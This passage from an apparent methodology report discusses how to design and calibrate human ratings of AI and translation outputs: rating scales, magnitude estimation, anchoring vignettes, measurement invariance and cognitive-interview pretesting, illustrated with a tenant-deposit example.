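The steps did no visible harm, and raters preferred them to the free slider (3.8 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). Zouhar and colleagues also claim a more stable ranking, but their two figures are practically identical. The smaller gap between raters could come from the steps, the descriptions, the clearer guidelines or the new tutorial, since all changed at the same time.

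In a larger test with ten systems, raters worked fastest when they saw three translations together, at 54 seconds per segment compared with 78 when they saw one. The average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points, though raters were no more consistent with themselves. As Graham and colleagues had worried, neighboring translations affected scores, but only slightly. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average.

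The number of translations on the screen had a larger effect on the scores themselves. The average score across the ten systems was 72.9 when raters saw one translation at a time, 79.7 with two and 76.9 with three. The order of the systems changed little, though the two best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, swapped places when raters saw two translations, and several of those below them moved by a place or two. A team that switches layouts between two evaluations could therefore see a system's score rise by several points even though the system hasn't changed.

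WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the largest changes for its November 2026 conference. The organizers planned to choose dynamically which translations people rate, so that people could judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones. In earlier years, automatic metrics decided which systems people saw. If the dynamic choice depends on earlier scores, it could bring some of the problems of adaptive pairing.

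*In the Blind* (2026) analyzes the ratings that the organizers released in August and September for translations its authors had selected from several models' outputs. The average score was 75.8 and the median was 85. For software texts the median was 95, so half of those scores fell in the top 5% of the scale.

### Magnitude estimation

Any line with two ends can run out of room like this. A rater who has given 95 to a good answer can't score a much better one much higher. In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens studied sensations such as loudness with magnitude estimation, which has no upper limit. The experimenter plays a reference tone and assigns it a number, such as 100. The listener then numbers every other tone in proportion, so a tone that sounds twice as loud gets 200 and one that sounds half as loud gets 50. In another version, listeners choose the reference number themselves.

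Stevens found that the reported strength of a sensation, $\psi$, followed a power of the physical strength of the stimulus, $\phi$:

$$\psi = k\,\phi^{a}$$

The constant $k$ only sets the size of the numbers. The exponent $a$ depends on the sense. For line length it is about 1, so a line twice as long looks twice as long. For loudness it is about 0.3 when $\phi$ is sound intensity, so a sound needs ten times the intensity to seem twice as loud ($10^{0.3} \approx 2$). For electric shock it is about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel roughly eleven times as strong.

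Stevens concluded that the numbers people gave form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful, as it is for weight but not for temperature in Celsius. He argued this because he had asked people for ratios and because the same power law then appeared in one sense after another. People could also match one sense directly to another, for example by adjusting a light until it seemed as bright as a sound was loud, and these matches agreed with the exponents for the two senses.

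The power law shows that people use numbers in an orderly way, but not that they perceive something they rate 200 as twice as great as something they rate 100. If people always reported the square root of the ratio they perceived, their answers would still follow a power law, with half the exponent, and the distortion could not be detected from the data.

### A worked example

Suppose three raters judge answers to the tenant against a reference answer set at 100.

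| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | log₁₀(A/100) | log₁₀(B/100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 0.301 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 150 | 75 | 0.176 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 0.602 | 0.778 |
| Average | 250 | 258 | 0.360 | 0.218 |

Raters 1 and 2 find A twice as helpful as B, and rater 3 finds B one and a half times as helpful as A. B has the higher plain average because rater 3 uses larger numbers and so counts for more. Base-10 logarithms turn ratios into differences, so twice as helpful becomes +0.301 and half as helpful becomes −0.301, however large the rater's numbers are. A has the higher average logarithm, and converting the averages back gives 229 for A and 165 for B, a ratio of about 1.4.

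Rater 3 may also spread her scores more widely than the others do, and taking logarithms doesn't correct this. Researchers can correct it by standardizing each rater's logarithms, as direct assessment does with raw scores, but then they can no longer tell how many times better one answer is than another. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so a rater can't give a 0 to a useless answer or a negative score to one that would cost the tenant her deposit.

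The reference answer also has to be chosen carefully. DeCastellarnau reports advice that a reference should be familiar to everyone and clearly distinct from zero. If the reference answer is excellent, most other answers have to fit between 0 and 100, and the method loses its main advantage. DeCastellarnau also reports an argument that judging in ratios is more work for respondents.

### From sentences to generated text

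Linguists borrowed the method to measure how natural sentences sound. In *Magnitude estimation of linguistic acceptability*, Bard, Robertson and Sorace (1996) had people judge each sentence in proportion to a reference sentence. They argued that this captured finer differences than the short scales linguists had been using and allowed stronger statistics. Judgments given as line lengths agreed with the numerical ones.

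Two later tests weakened the case for magnitude estimation. Weskott and Fanselow (2011), in *On the informativity of different measures of linguistic acceptability*, had people judge German sentences with magnitude estimation, a seven-point scale and a yes/no choice. Magnitude estimation was no more informative than the other two, and it tended to produce more variation unrelated to the sentences.

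Sprouse (2011), in *A test of the cognitive assumptions of magnitude estimation*, tested whether people judge ratios when they estimate the acceptability of sentences. If they do, doubling a quantity and then tripling it should give the same result as tripling it and then doubling it. Acceptability judgments failed this test. A likely reason is that nobody knows what a sentence with zero acceptability would be, and ratios are meaningless without a zero. Helpfulness has the same problem, because an answer can be worse than no help.

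Researchers still adopted magnitude estimation to evaluate generated text. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes a study by Siddharthan and Katsos in which people chose their own range of numbers and judged a system's use of causal connectives against a fixed reference item. In *RankME* (2018), Novikova, Dušek and Rieser combined magnitude estimation with comparison by having raters score all the systems' outputs relative to one another.

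The study used 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into short texts, and three crowd workers judged each output. Workers used a six-point scale, plain magnitude estimation or RankME. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) when workers rated each quality in a separate task.

| | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
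| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME did best on all three qualities, and by a wide margin on naturalness. But the continuous numbers may not be the reason, because RankME also differs from the six-point scale in other ways, including the reference item and the chance to compare outputs side by side. Novikova and colleagues reduced the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and fed them to TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks players from game results. TrueSkill put the systems in the same order as the original scores on all three qualities, so the size of the score differences did not affect the ranking, at least with three systems.

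How the questions were grouped mattered as much as the scale. When workers judged all three qualities in one task, the ICC for overall quality was 0.22 or lower with every method, and the six-point scale had the highest ICC for informativeness, at 0.93. When workers judged the qualities in separate tasks, the correlation between naturalness and overall quality on the six-point scale fell from 0.54 to about zero. Some of the drop is probably because workers who judged naturalness separately didn't see the data that the text was supposed to express.

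The organizers of the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition between systems of this kind, then used RankME to compare 20 submitted systems and a baseline. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports that workers produced 4,239 five-way rankings for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. Each criterion had a clear winner, but 13 systems for naturalness and 11 for quality shared second place because their results were too close to separate.

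### Extra precision or extra digits

Whether a finer scale helps depends on how its steps compare with the rater's error, which can be roughly estimated from the contrastive ESA experiment. If two raters' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average gap between their scores is about 1.13 times the standard deviation of one rater's error. With ESA's free slider, two raters differed by 15.9 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. When one rater scored the same translation twice, the scores differed by 5.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.

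Rounding to steps of width $w$ adds a variance of about $w^2/12$. The table shows the proportional increase in a score's error variance, which is roughly the proportion of extra ratings needed to offset it.

| Steps on a 0–100 scale | Different raters score the responses | One rater scores all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (101 positions) | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5 points (21 positions) | 1% | 8% |
| 10 points (11 positions) | 4% | 30% |
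| 25 points (5 positions) | 26% | 190% |

When different raters score the responses being compared, a slider is barely more precise than an 11-point scale, because differences between raters are much larger than the rounding error. Even with a five-point scale, about one extra rating for every four would make up for the lost precision. When one rater scores all the responses being compared, as when clinicians had patients rate their own pain, the ratings are consistent enough that five points are too coarse. Steps of 5 or 10 on a 0–100 scale recover most of the lost precision.

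The right-hand column probably overstates how much error coarse scales add, because raters may have remembered their first score. In the larger experiment, when raters saw one translation at a time, their two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7 points on average. With differences that large, a five-point scale would add about 70% to the error variance, and steps of 10 would add about 11%. These raters were also professionals who had marked every error before scoring. Crowd workers who skim a long answer and move a slider are unlikely to be as consistent.

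Extra positions also help only in the part of the scale that raters use. If half of the software translations score 95 or more, most positions on a 101-point scale are little used. Lewis and Sauro found that unused positions can also make a scale look more precise than it is. Converted to a 0–100 range, scores on the 150-point effort scale had a smaller standard deviation than those on an ordinary ease question (17.9 against 23.3), but hardly anyone had gone above 115. When Lewis and Sauro treated 115 as the top of the scale, the standard deviation rose to 23.3, the same as for the ordinary question.

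Ratings that take more effort can separate systems that a fine scale cannot. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on a small sample from the 2024 WMT evaluation, ESA scores put seven of eight systems in a single group, while the paper's own protocol could separate all eight. In that protocol, as *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes it, raters give each error one of five severity levels and score accuracy and fluency separately, and a formula calculates the overall score. The extra detail came from what the raters had to look for in the text.

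For the tenant's question, a single helpfulness score from whichever rater is free doesn't need a slider. A 0–100 scale is worth trying when the same rater scores all the responses to a request and the developers want to know how much the responses differ as well as how they rank. In that case, clickable steps of 5 or 10 with a description for each band are safer than an unmarked line. Magnitude estimation is harder to justify, because it did not measure ratios as claimed when linguists tested it, and RankME's advantage may come from showing raters the outputs together.

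## Making ratings comparable across raters and cultures

In the translation experiments, two raters' scores for the same text differed much more than one rater's two scores did. Raters differ from each other for several reasons, which call for different repairs. Suppose five raters score the same five answers to the tenant's question:

| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Answer E |
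|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Strict | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Likes the end points | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Likes the middle | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Thinks "helpful" means polite | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The first four raters agree about the answers but use the numbers differently. This creates some ties, but none of them scores a worse answer above a better one. The last rater uses the numbers in the ordinary way but is judging something other than what the first four are.

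Strictness lowers a rater's average score, while a preference for the end points of the scale (an extreme response style) widens the spread of her scores and a preference for the middle narrows it. The spread matters when developers use the size of the gap between two scores, for example to decide how strongly a rater prefers one answer, because the extreme rater's preferences then count for more. Mixing positively and negatively worded statements doesn't help against extreme responding, so, as Weijters and colleagues point out, researchers have to correct for it statistically afterwards.

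### Do countries use scales differently?

One way to check whether people in different countries use a rating scale the same way is to have them score the same description. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, did this with people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. Participants read about five imaginary people with increasingly poor mobility and rated how much difficulty each had moving around, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The table gives average ratings at four of the sites.

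| Site | People | Mildest case | Middle case | Most severe case | Mildest to most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navrongo, Ghana | 148 | 1.27 | 3.59 | 4.72 | 3.45 |
| Vadu, India | 1,307 | 1.55 | 2.88 | 4.18 | 2.63 |
| Purworejo, Indonesia | 2,970 | 1.31 | 2.61 | 4.35 | 3.04 |
| Filabavi, Vietnam | 2,217 | 1.13 | 3.01 | 4.82 | 3.69 |

The middle case scored almost a point higher in Ghana than in Indonesia. The averages also span much less of the scale in India than in Vietnam, because Indian respondents seem to favor the middle of the scale and Vietnamese respondents the extremes.

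This difference may not be cultural, because each site is one local population and the sites differ in more than nationality. At the Indian site, 91% of participants had no more than primary education, compared with 10% at the Vietnamese site. Confusion can also look like a middle response style, because random answers pull every average toward the middle. Indian ratings of the most severe case varied more than twice as much as Vietnamese ones (a standard deviation of 1.18 against 0.50), and on two memory and learning questions the Indian participants rated the worst case as less severe than the second worst. Translated labels may also differ in strength. In the Belgian experiment, labeling every point changed how often people chose the end points, so a gap found with one format may shrink or grow with another.

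### Reported political influence in China and Mexico

Differences in how people use a rating scale can reverse a comparison between groups. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five options ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more influence than the Mexicans, even though Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office in a free election.

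Chinese and Mexican respondents rated their own political influence and that of five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. These descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, ranged from Alison, who joined her neighbors in backing an opposition candidate who was about to win, to Moses, who couldn't vote, felt that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. Moses's situation is the same whoever reads about it, so if Chinese and Mexican respondents score him differently, the difference should come from how they use the scale. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his.

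In a standard statistical comparison that controlled for age, sex and education, the Chinese respondents scored 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexican respondents, but with the vignettes included they scored 0.36 below. The Chinese respondents chose "little say" over "no say" at a much lower level of influence.

There is no objective measure of political influence to check this result against, and the provinces were a pretest rather than national samples. King and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on eyesight, which can be measured objectively. People in China and Slovakia reported about equal difficulty recognizing a friend across the road, but an eye chart showed that the Chinese participants had considerably worse sight. Correcting the answers with vignettes produced a gap in the same direction as the eye chart.

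### The correction with two vignettes

The simplest correction discards the number itself and records only where it falls relative to the person's own vignette scores. For the tenant's question, the vignettes would be two fixed answers, a weak one and a strong one, that every rater scores. A real answer can then be in one of five positions:

1. below the weak vignette
2. equal to the weak vignette
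3. between the two
4. equal to the strong vignette
5. above the strong vignette

Suppose raters P and Q both give the same answer a 4. P gave the weak and strong vignettes 3 and 5, so the answer falls between them, in position 3. Q gave them 2 and 3, so the answer is above both, in position 5. P and Q gave identical scores but disagree about whether the answer is better than the strong vignette. The correction can also show agreement where the scores differ. If a third rater gave the vignettes 1 and 3 and the answer a 2, she and P would both put it in position 3.

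With $J$ vignettes there are $2J+1$ positions. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* used three vignettes to turn a five-point scale into a seven-point one. But a rater can't always use every position. P gave the strong vignette the top score, so she can't put anything in position 5. Q can't use position 3, because there is no whole number between 2 and 3. Her 4s and 5s both become position 5, so her original scores are more informative for comparing two answers she scored herself.

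King and colleagues also give a version for continuous scores, in which $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the rater's scores for the weak and strong vignettes and $y$ is her score for the answer:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

On a scale where the weak vignette is 0 and the strong one is 1, P's corrected score is (4 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 0.5 and Q's is (4 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 2. This resembles the standardization used in translation evaluation, but it measures each rater against fixed answers instead of the batch that rater happened to receive.

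### Tied and misordered vignettes

Raters sometimes give both vignettes the same score, or score the weak one higher. Wand, King and Lau list every such case in *anchors*, a guide to their software for the method. When more than one of the five conditions is true, the answer gets a range of positions.

| Weak vignette | Strong vignette | Answer's score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
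| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

In the sixth row the answer is both below the weak vignette and above the strong one, so the correction reveals nothing about it.

How often respondents tie or misorder vignettes depends on the vignettes. In a Sydney survey with three of them, described in *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life*, 12.6% of responses had ties and only 1.4% were misordered. In the political freedom data that Wand and colleagues analyze, only 773 of 3,500 people scored six vignettes without contradicting the researchers' order. One problematic pair described a woman who often criticizes the government in newspapers and a man who speaks his mind to anyone, believing he won't be punished. The researchers had ranked the woman as freer, but respondents more often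 rated the man higher. Reordering the vignettes to match most people's answers raised the count to 1,246.

An analyst can drop the ranges, spread each one evenly over the positions it covers, use other information about the respondent to guess the most likely position, or assume the worst case, in which as many people as possible share one position. Wand and colleagues show that these four methods give quite different results from the same data. A project with many ties should therefore rewrite its vignettes before working on the statistics.

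### The statistical model

King and colleagues' full model separates what a person perceives from where she draws the lines between scale points. In rating terms, an answer has a quality $\mu$, and the rater perceives it with some random error. She gives the score $k$ if her perception falls between two thresholds:

$$\tau_{k-1} < \mu + \text{error} < \tau_k$$

A strict rater has high thresholds. A rater who favors the end points has thresholds close to the middle, so even mild opinions land on 1 or 5. Ordinary scores alone can't show whether a high score comes from a good answer or from low thresholds. Vignettes separate the two because each vignette has the same quality for every rater, so consistent differences in vignette scores must come from the thresholds.

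The model predicts thresholds from characteristics such as age, education and country, so only some respondents have to score the vignettes. This saves money, but the method works only if those characteristics predict how people use the scale. It also assumes that everyone perceives the vignettes equally precisely. *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions* relaxes this assumption.

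Several raters can score the same model output, and Rasch models can estimate each rater's strictness from that overlap. Survey respondents each rate themselves, so they have no shared item to compare unless the survey includes vignettes. For ratings of model outputs, vignettes are most valuable where there is no overlap, as in PRISM, whose participants each rated their own conversations.

### Two assumptions and how they fared

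The method assumes response consistency, meaning that a person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the real target. It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands a vignette the same way, apart from random error. In pretests, King and colleagues found that equivalence failed for a proposed vignette that described a very healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometers. Some participants in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would even consider running so far must be peculiar, and so less healthy.

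Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people in England, 1,782 of whom rated their memory and concentration and 1,280 their mobility. If everyone understands two vignettes alike, the perceived distance between them shouldn't vary with characteristics such as education and wealth, but it did. To test response consistency, the researchers used memory tests, walking speed and similar measures to estimate how strictly people judged themselves, then compared that with how strictly they judged the vignettes. The two standards differed for both abilities, although a weaker test, which needs fewer assumptions, did not reject consistency for memory and concentration. People under 65 who weren't working, for example, reported more trouble with memory than their test scores suggested, but did not judge the vignettes as harshly. They may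 have been trying to justify not working.

More than 93% of these people put the three vignettes in the expected order, so a correct order is weak evidence that the assumptions hold. With large samples, tests can also reject an assumption because of tiny departures from it. More worryingly, the correction made the self-ratings worse. Their correlation with the objective measures fell from 0.51 to 0.46 for memory and concentration and from 0.42 to 0.40 for mobility. Bago d'Uva and colleagues cite another study in which vignettes did bring reports of drinking closer to an objective measure, perhaps because drinking is a narrower concept.

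Hirve and colleagues found that both assumptions failed between countries and concluded that vignettes could not be used to adjust ratings across their sites. Within countries, equivalence held mainly at the African sites, but that may be because their samples were small. The African sites where it held had between 105 and 213 people rating the mobility vignettes, too few to detect modest differences, while it failed in Tanzania, which had 1,412. India is the exception, with a large sample and no sign of failure.

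Defenders of the method reply that the assumptions don't have to hold exactly. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, argues that the correction helps whenever a person's bias on the vignettes is close enough to their bias on the real question. If a rater is 1 point too generous to real answers and 0.7 too generous to the vignettes, the correction leaves an error of only 0.3. But if the rater recognizes the vignettes as a test and is half a point too harsh on them, the correction increases the error to 1.5. The English results show that the correction can do harm, so a project should check corrected scores against an outside criterion before using them.

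### Measurement invariance

Vignettes correct for differences in how people use the answer options, but they assume that everyone understands the question in the same way. Measurement invariance is the broader requirement that people from different groups who perceive the same level of a quality give it the same score on average.

The usual test needs several questions about one quality. Suppose raters in two countries score answers on accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and a statistical model treats all three as signs of overall helpfulness:

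$$\text{score} = \text{starting level} + \text{slope} \times \text{helpfulness} + \text{error}$$

Researchers fit the model to both countries' ratings in three increasingly strict steps. They check whether the same questions belong together in both countries, then whether each question has the same slope, and finally whether each has the same starting level. If forcing the slopes to be equal makes the model fit much worse, a one-point gain in helpfulness moves scores by different amounts in the two countries, and correlations are not comparable. If only the starting levels differ, researchers can compare relationships between scores but not averages.

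A related method is to match raters or responses on their overall scores, then check, one question at a time, whether the groups still differ. Johnson concludes in *Approaches to Equivalence in Cross-Cultural and Cross-National Survey Research* that no single method is enough to establish that questions are equivalent across cultures.

In ordinary surveys, if people in one country score every question half a point higher, these tests can't show whether they are more lenient or actually healthier or more satisfied. Rating projects can avoid this problem by having both groups score the same responses. A general gap then can't come from differences in the responses, though it could still come from leniency or a real difference of opinion.

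Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the idea to feedback data. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each rater may be consistent, so a retest would not reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing groups statistically or asking raters how they understood the criterion.

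### Strictness or a difference in values

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when raters disagree because they read the criterion differently, the question needs improving, and when they disagree because they hold different values, models should represent several views. Correcting ratings without knowing why raters disagree can erase the views a project set out to collect.

The order of a rater's scores helps distinguish real disagreement from differences in how raters use the scale. Strictness and response styles stretch, squeeze or shift a scale, but they don't reverse it. If one rater consistently prefers a firm letter that threatens the landlord with court, and another consistently prefers a friendly request, adjusting for strictness can't make them agree. They have different ideas of what would help the tenant, or of how people should treat each other. A single reversal could be random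 error, so repeated judgments are needed to show a real disagreement.

A rater who gives everything low scores may be strict, or she may believe that an AI system shouldn't give legal advice at all. Vignettes can't distinguish the two if they are also AI answers, because she will score them low for the same reason, and the correction will treat her objection as strictness. Standardizing each rater's scores also removes her objection. If a whole country shares it, correcting by country removes an interesting finding from the data.

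The vignettes can also contain a value judgment. If the strong vignette includes a threat of court action, raters who dislike confrontation will score it low, and the software will record them as misordering the vignettes. The safest vignettes differ in one concrete respect that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether the answer tells the tenant what to do next. Developers should keep the original scores and report results with and without the correction.

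### Calibration items in feedback data

No large collection of human feedback for training language models seems to have used anchoring vignettes. Some evaluations come close by having raters judge shared items. The 2025 translation evaluation gave every rater for a language the same control task. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a small study of how well answers to coding requests suit different users, six people each judged ten regular items, plus two calibration items that everyone judged. Two shared items can reveal a gross misunderstanding, but they aren't enough to show much about how a person uses a scale.

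More often, projects try to calibrate raters by talking to them. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, briefed its raters in a virtual session and had them discuss ambiguous cases in a shared channel. Discussion can clarify what a criterion means, which vignettes can't do. But most examples had only one rater, so it is seldom possible to tell from the data whether raters in different languages applied the same standard.

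A set for the tenant's question could consist of four answers to one fixed request:

| Answer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sympathizes and says deposits can be a problem, with no steps |
| 2 | Tells the tenant to write to the landlord, without saying what to write |
| 3 | Explains what to write and which evidence to attach |
| 4 | Adds a ready-made letter and explains what to do if the landlord refuses |

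All four answers should have the same tone and, as far as possible, the same length, or raters who like long answers will appear to use the scale differently. None should contain a hidden legal error, such as a wrong deadline, because raters who know the deadline would in effect be reading a different answer from those who don't, which breaks the assumption of equivalence. Without such errors, however, the set can't correct for differences in how harshly raters punish mistakes.

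The 2009 guide recommends spacing vignettes evenly over the range that real scores cover, since two that are nearly alike add little and an absurdly bad one adds nothing. If nearly all the real answers are good, most of the vignettes should be good too. The guide also recommends mixing up their order so that raters don't simply assign one to each scale point. It recommends asking the real question first, but the experiments in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* favored putting the vignettes first, because they teach people what the scale means. A rating project could put a few vignettes at the start for practice and hide the rest among real answers for the correction.

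The number of calibration items matters because a rater's score for each vignette contains random error. Suppose, as in the earlier reliability example, that real differences between responses contribute a variance of 1.0, leniency 0.2 and random error 0.8. Subtracting each rater's average calibration score removes the leniency but adds the error in that average, which is 0.8 divided by the number of items.

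| Calibration items per rater | Variance from leniency or from correcting it | ICC (absolute agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no correction | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Leniency known exactly | 0 | 0.56 |

With these figures, correcting from fewer than four items does more harm than good, and even sixteen bring only a modest gain. Four items would be plenty if raters differed more in leniency. Comparing groups takes far fewer items per person, because fifty raters who score two vignettes each supply a hundred scores for estimating the group's average. Eight calibration items add only 4% to the work of a rater who scores two hundred answers, but if a second rater is available, the money may be better spent on having them score the real answers too.

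## Testing the rating task before collecting data

Calibration items only correct differences in how raters use a scale. The designer needs another way to find out whether raters misunderstand the question, preferably before paying for thousands of ratings. Many survey teams spend weeks or months testing draft questions on people, and Eckman and colleagues suggest that the same testing could improve the instructions for raters.

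### How a cognitive interview works

The main tool is the cognitive interview, in which a person answers a draft question and explains how she understood it and reached her answer. The survey methodologists Paul Beatty and Gordon Willis define its purpose as judging the quality of the answers or finding out whether the question produces the information its author intended.

*Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004) traces the practice of asking people how they understood a survey question to William Belson, whose interviewers in 1960s London asked about questions people had answered the day before. People can't reliably remember what they were thinking a day earlier, so interviewers now ask right away.

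Testing starts with recruiting people like those who will do the rating. For the tenant's question, the group should include some who know nothing about landlord law. Better-educated people tend to explain their thinking more usefully, but a team that interviews only them may miss problems that others have.

The rater then scores an answer while saying whatever goes through her mind. Thinking aloud works best for thoughts still in short-term memory, such as what she remembers about her own deposit. It works less well for showing how she understands words. Willis points out that understanding a term doesn't meet the conditions for trusting such reports. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "polite" won't mention it, because she doesn't know there is another reading.

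Interviewers ask follow-up questions, called probes. They write some in advance, such as "What does 'helpful' mean to you here?", and improvise others when a rater hesitates or contradicts herself. But Beatty found that people had considerable trouble choosing an answer when the interviewer asked for more information, and little trouble when the interviewer steered them back to the question, so it is safer to record the score before probing.

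Presser and colleagues describe an experiment in which four experienced interviewers probed as they usually did, while four less experienced ones probed only when a person showed signs of difficulty. The experienced interviewers reported many more problems, but coders who read the transcripts agreed less often about whether those problems were real. The less experienced interviewers had also learned what counts as a problem, which may explain part of the difference.

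After the interviews, the team codes each problem in the recordings. A simple scheme separates misunderstandings of the question from other difficulties, such as not knowing the law or not finding a suitable scale point. The team then revises the question and tests it on new people, since the first group has already learned what the designer meant.

### How many interviews are enough

Teams often stop after about ten cognitive interviews. Willis defends small samples because the aim isn't to estimate a percentage and a single interview can expose a bad question. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, reply that nobody knows in advance whether that interview will be the fifth or the fiftieth.

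Suppose a problem affects a share $p$ of raters, and an interview detects it with probability $d$ when it occurs. The chance that at least one of $n$ interviews reveals it is

$$P = 1 - (1 - dp)^n$$

The table shows this chance when an interview detects the problem half the time it occurs.

| Share of raters affected | 5 interviews | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 40 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
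| 50% | 76% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 64% |

Blair and Conrad used real interviews to test how many are needed to find the problems in a set of survey questions. They deliberately damaged the wording of 60 questions, and ten interviewers held 90 interviews, which revealed 210 different problems. The researchers then drew random sets of interviews from the 90 and counted the problems each set had found. Five interviews found 47 problems on average, or 22%. Ten found about a third, twenty found half, and fifty found 80%. Serious problems tended to be found sooner, but even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the most serious ones had less than a 50% chance of being found.

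These figures may be too pessimistic for a rating task. Most of the interviewers were new to the method, and some of the 210 problems may have been false alarms. A rating task has only a few questions, so each person can score several answers in one interview. Someone who confuses helpfulness with politeness will probably do so every time, which gives the interviewer several chances to notice. If each answer gave an independent 50% chance of noticing, ten interviews with three answers each would have an 85% chance of catching a misreading shared by 20% of raters, compared with 65% for one answer each.

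### Do different teams find the same problems?

Teams that test the same questions often disagree about which ones have problems. Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005), in *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, had three research organizations examine 83 survey questions using expert review, a checklist and nine cognitive interviews per organization. How often one organization flagged a question correlated only 0.34 to 0.38 with how often another did. Each researcher interviewed just three people, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. The checklist didn't help in choosing which questions to fix, because it found a fault in almost every one.

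In another experiment, three organizations each held ten cognitive interviews about the same questionnaire, using their usual methods. The problems they found overlapped only modestly. The team that found the fewest was the only one that relied on interviewers' notes and memory instead of listening to the recordings. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau report a more encouraging, older comparison in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, where two organizations' cognitive interviews correlated at 0.68 in how often they found a problem with each question.

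A stricter test of a pretesting method is whether the problems it finds predict bad data. Yan and colleagues compared five ways of evaluating 15 survey questions. The methods ranked the questions quite differently, but the cognitive interviews agreed considerably with statistical estimates of validity. *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) used questions whose true answers researchers could look up in records. Expert review alone explained 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions, cognitive interviews alone explained 7%, and the two together explained 41%. Cognitive interviews were better than expert review at predicting which questions people would leave unanswered. The accuracy results come from questions with checkable answers, so they apply more to "Is this deadline correct?" than to "How helpful is this answer?".

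Finding a fault is also easier than fixing it. In a follow-up to the study of 83 questions, researchers rewrote the 12 that had most consistently looked faulty in testing and randomly assigned people to the old or new versions. The testing had correctly predicted which questions would cause trouble in the field, but the new versions generally did no better. The researchers had not tested the new wording before using it, and several questions were hard to fix because they had more than one fault.

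### Other tests, from cheapest to most expensive

**Expert review** needs no raters. For the tenant's question, a housing lawyer and a survey designer could each read the draft and list what might go wrong. In one comparison that Yan and colleagues summarize, expert panels were the most cost-effective method, and expert panels and behavior coding (described below) found more types of problems than the other methods. But experts can't reliably predict what raters will do. In the study by Rothgeb and colleagues, expert reviews and cognitive interviews each flagged about half the questions, but the correlation between the two methods was only 0.27.

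A small pilot, in which perhaps 20 raters do the real task, shows how long judgments take, how often raters say they can't judge, and whether the scores bunch together. Reading a 400-word answer takes about a minute and a half, so if the typical rater spends 25 seconds on one, she hasn't read it. Slow judgments are harder to interpret. One survey study found that slow answers were more often wrong, but a slow rater may simply be careful. Presser and colleagues found no scientific evidence for the old textbook claim that 12 to 50 trial interviews would reveal a questionnaire's main faults. A pilot also won't detect people who misunderstand a question without showing it.

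In **behavior coding**, a method from interview surveys, coders listen to recordings and count events such as a person asking what the question means. Questions with many such events need rewriting. Raters usually work alone at a screen, so the nearest equivalent is to log when they reopen the guidelines, go back or change a score. In the comparison that favored expert panels, behavior coding gave the most consistent results from one trial to the next, but it didn't show what caused a problem.

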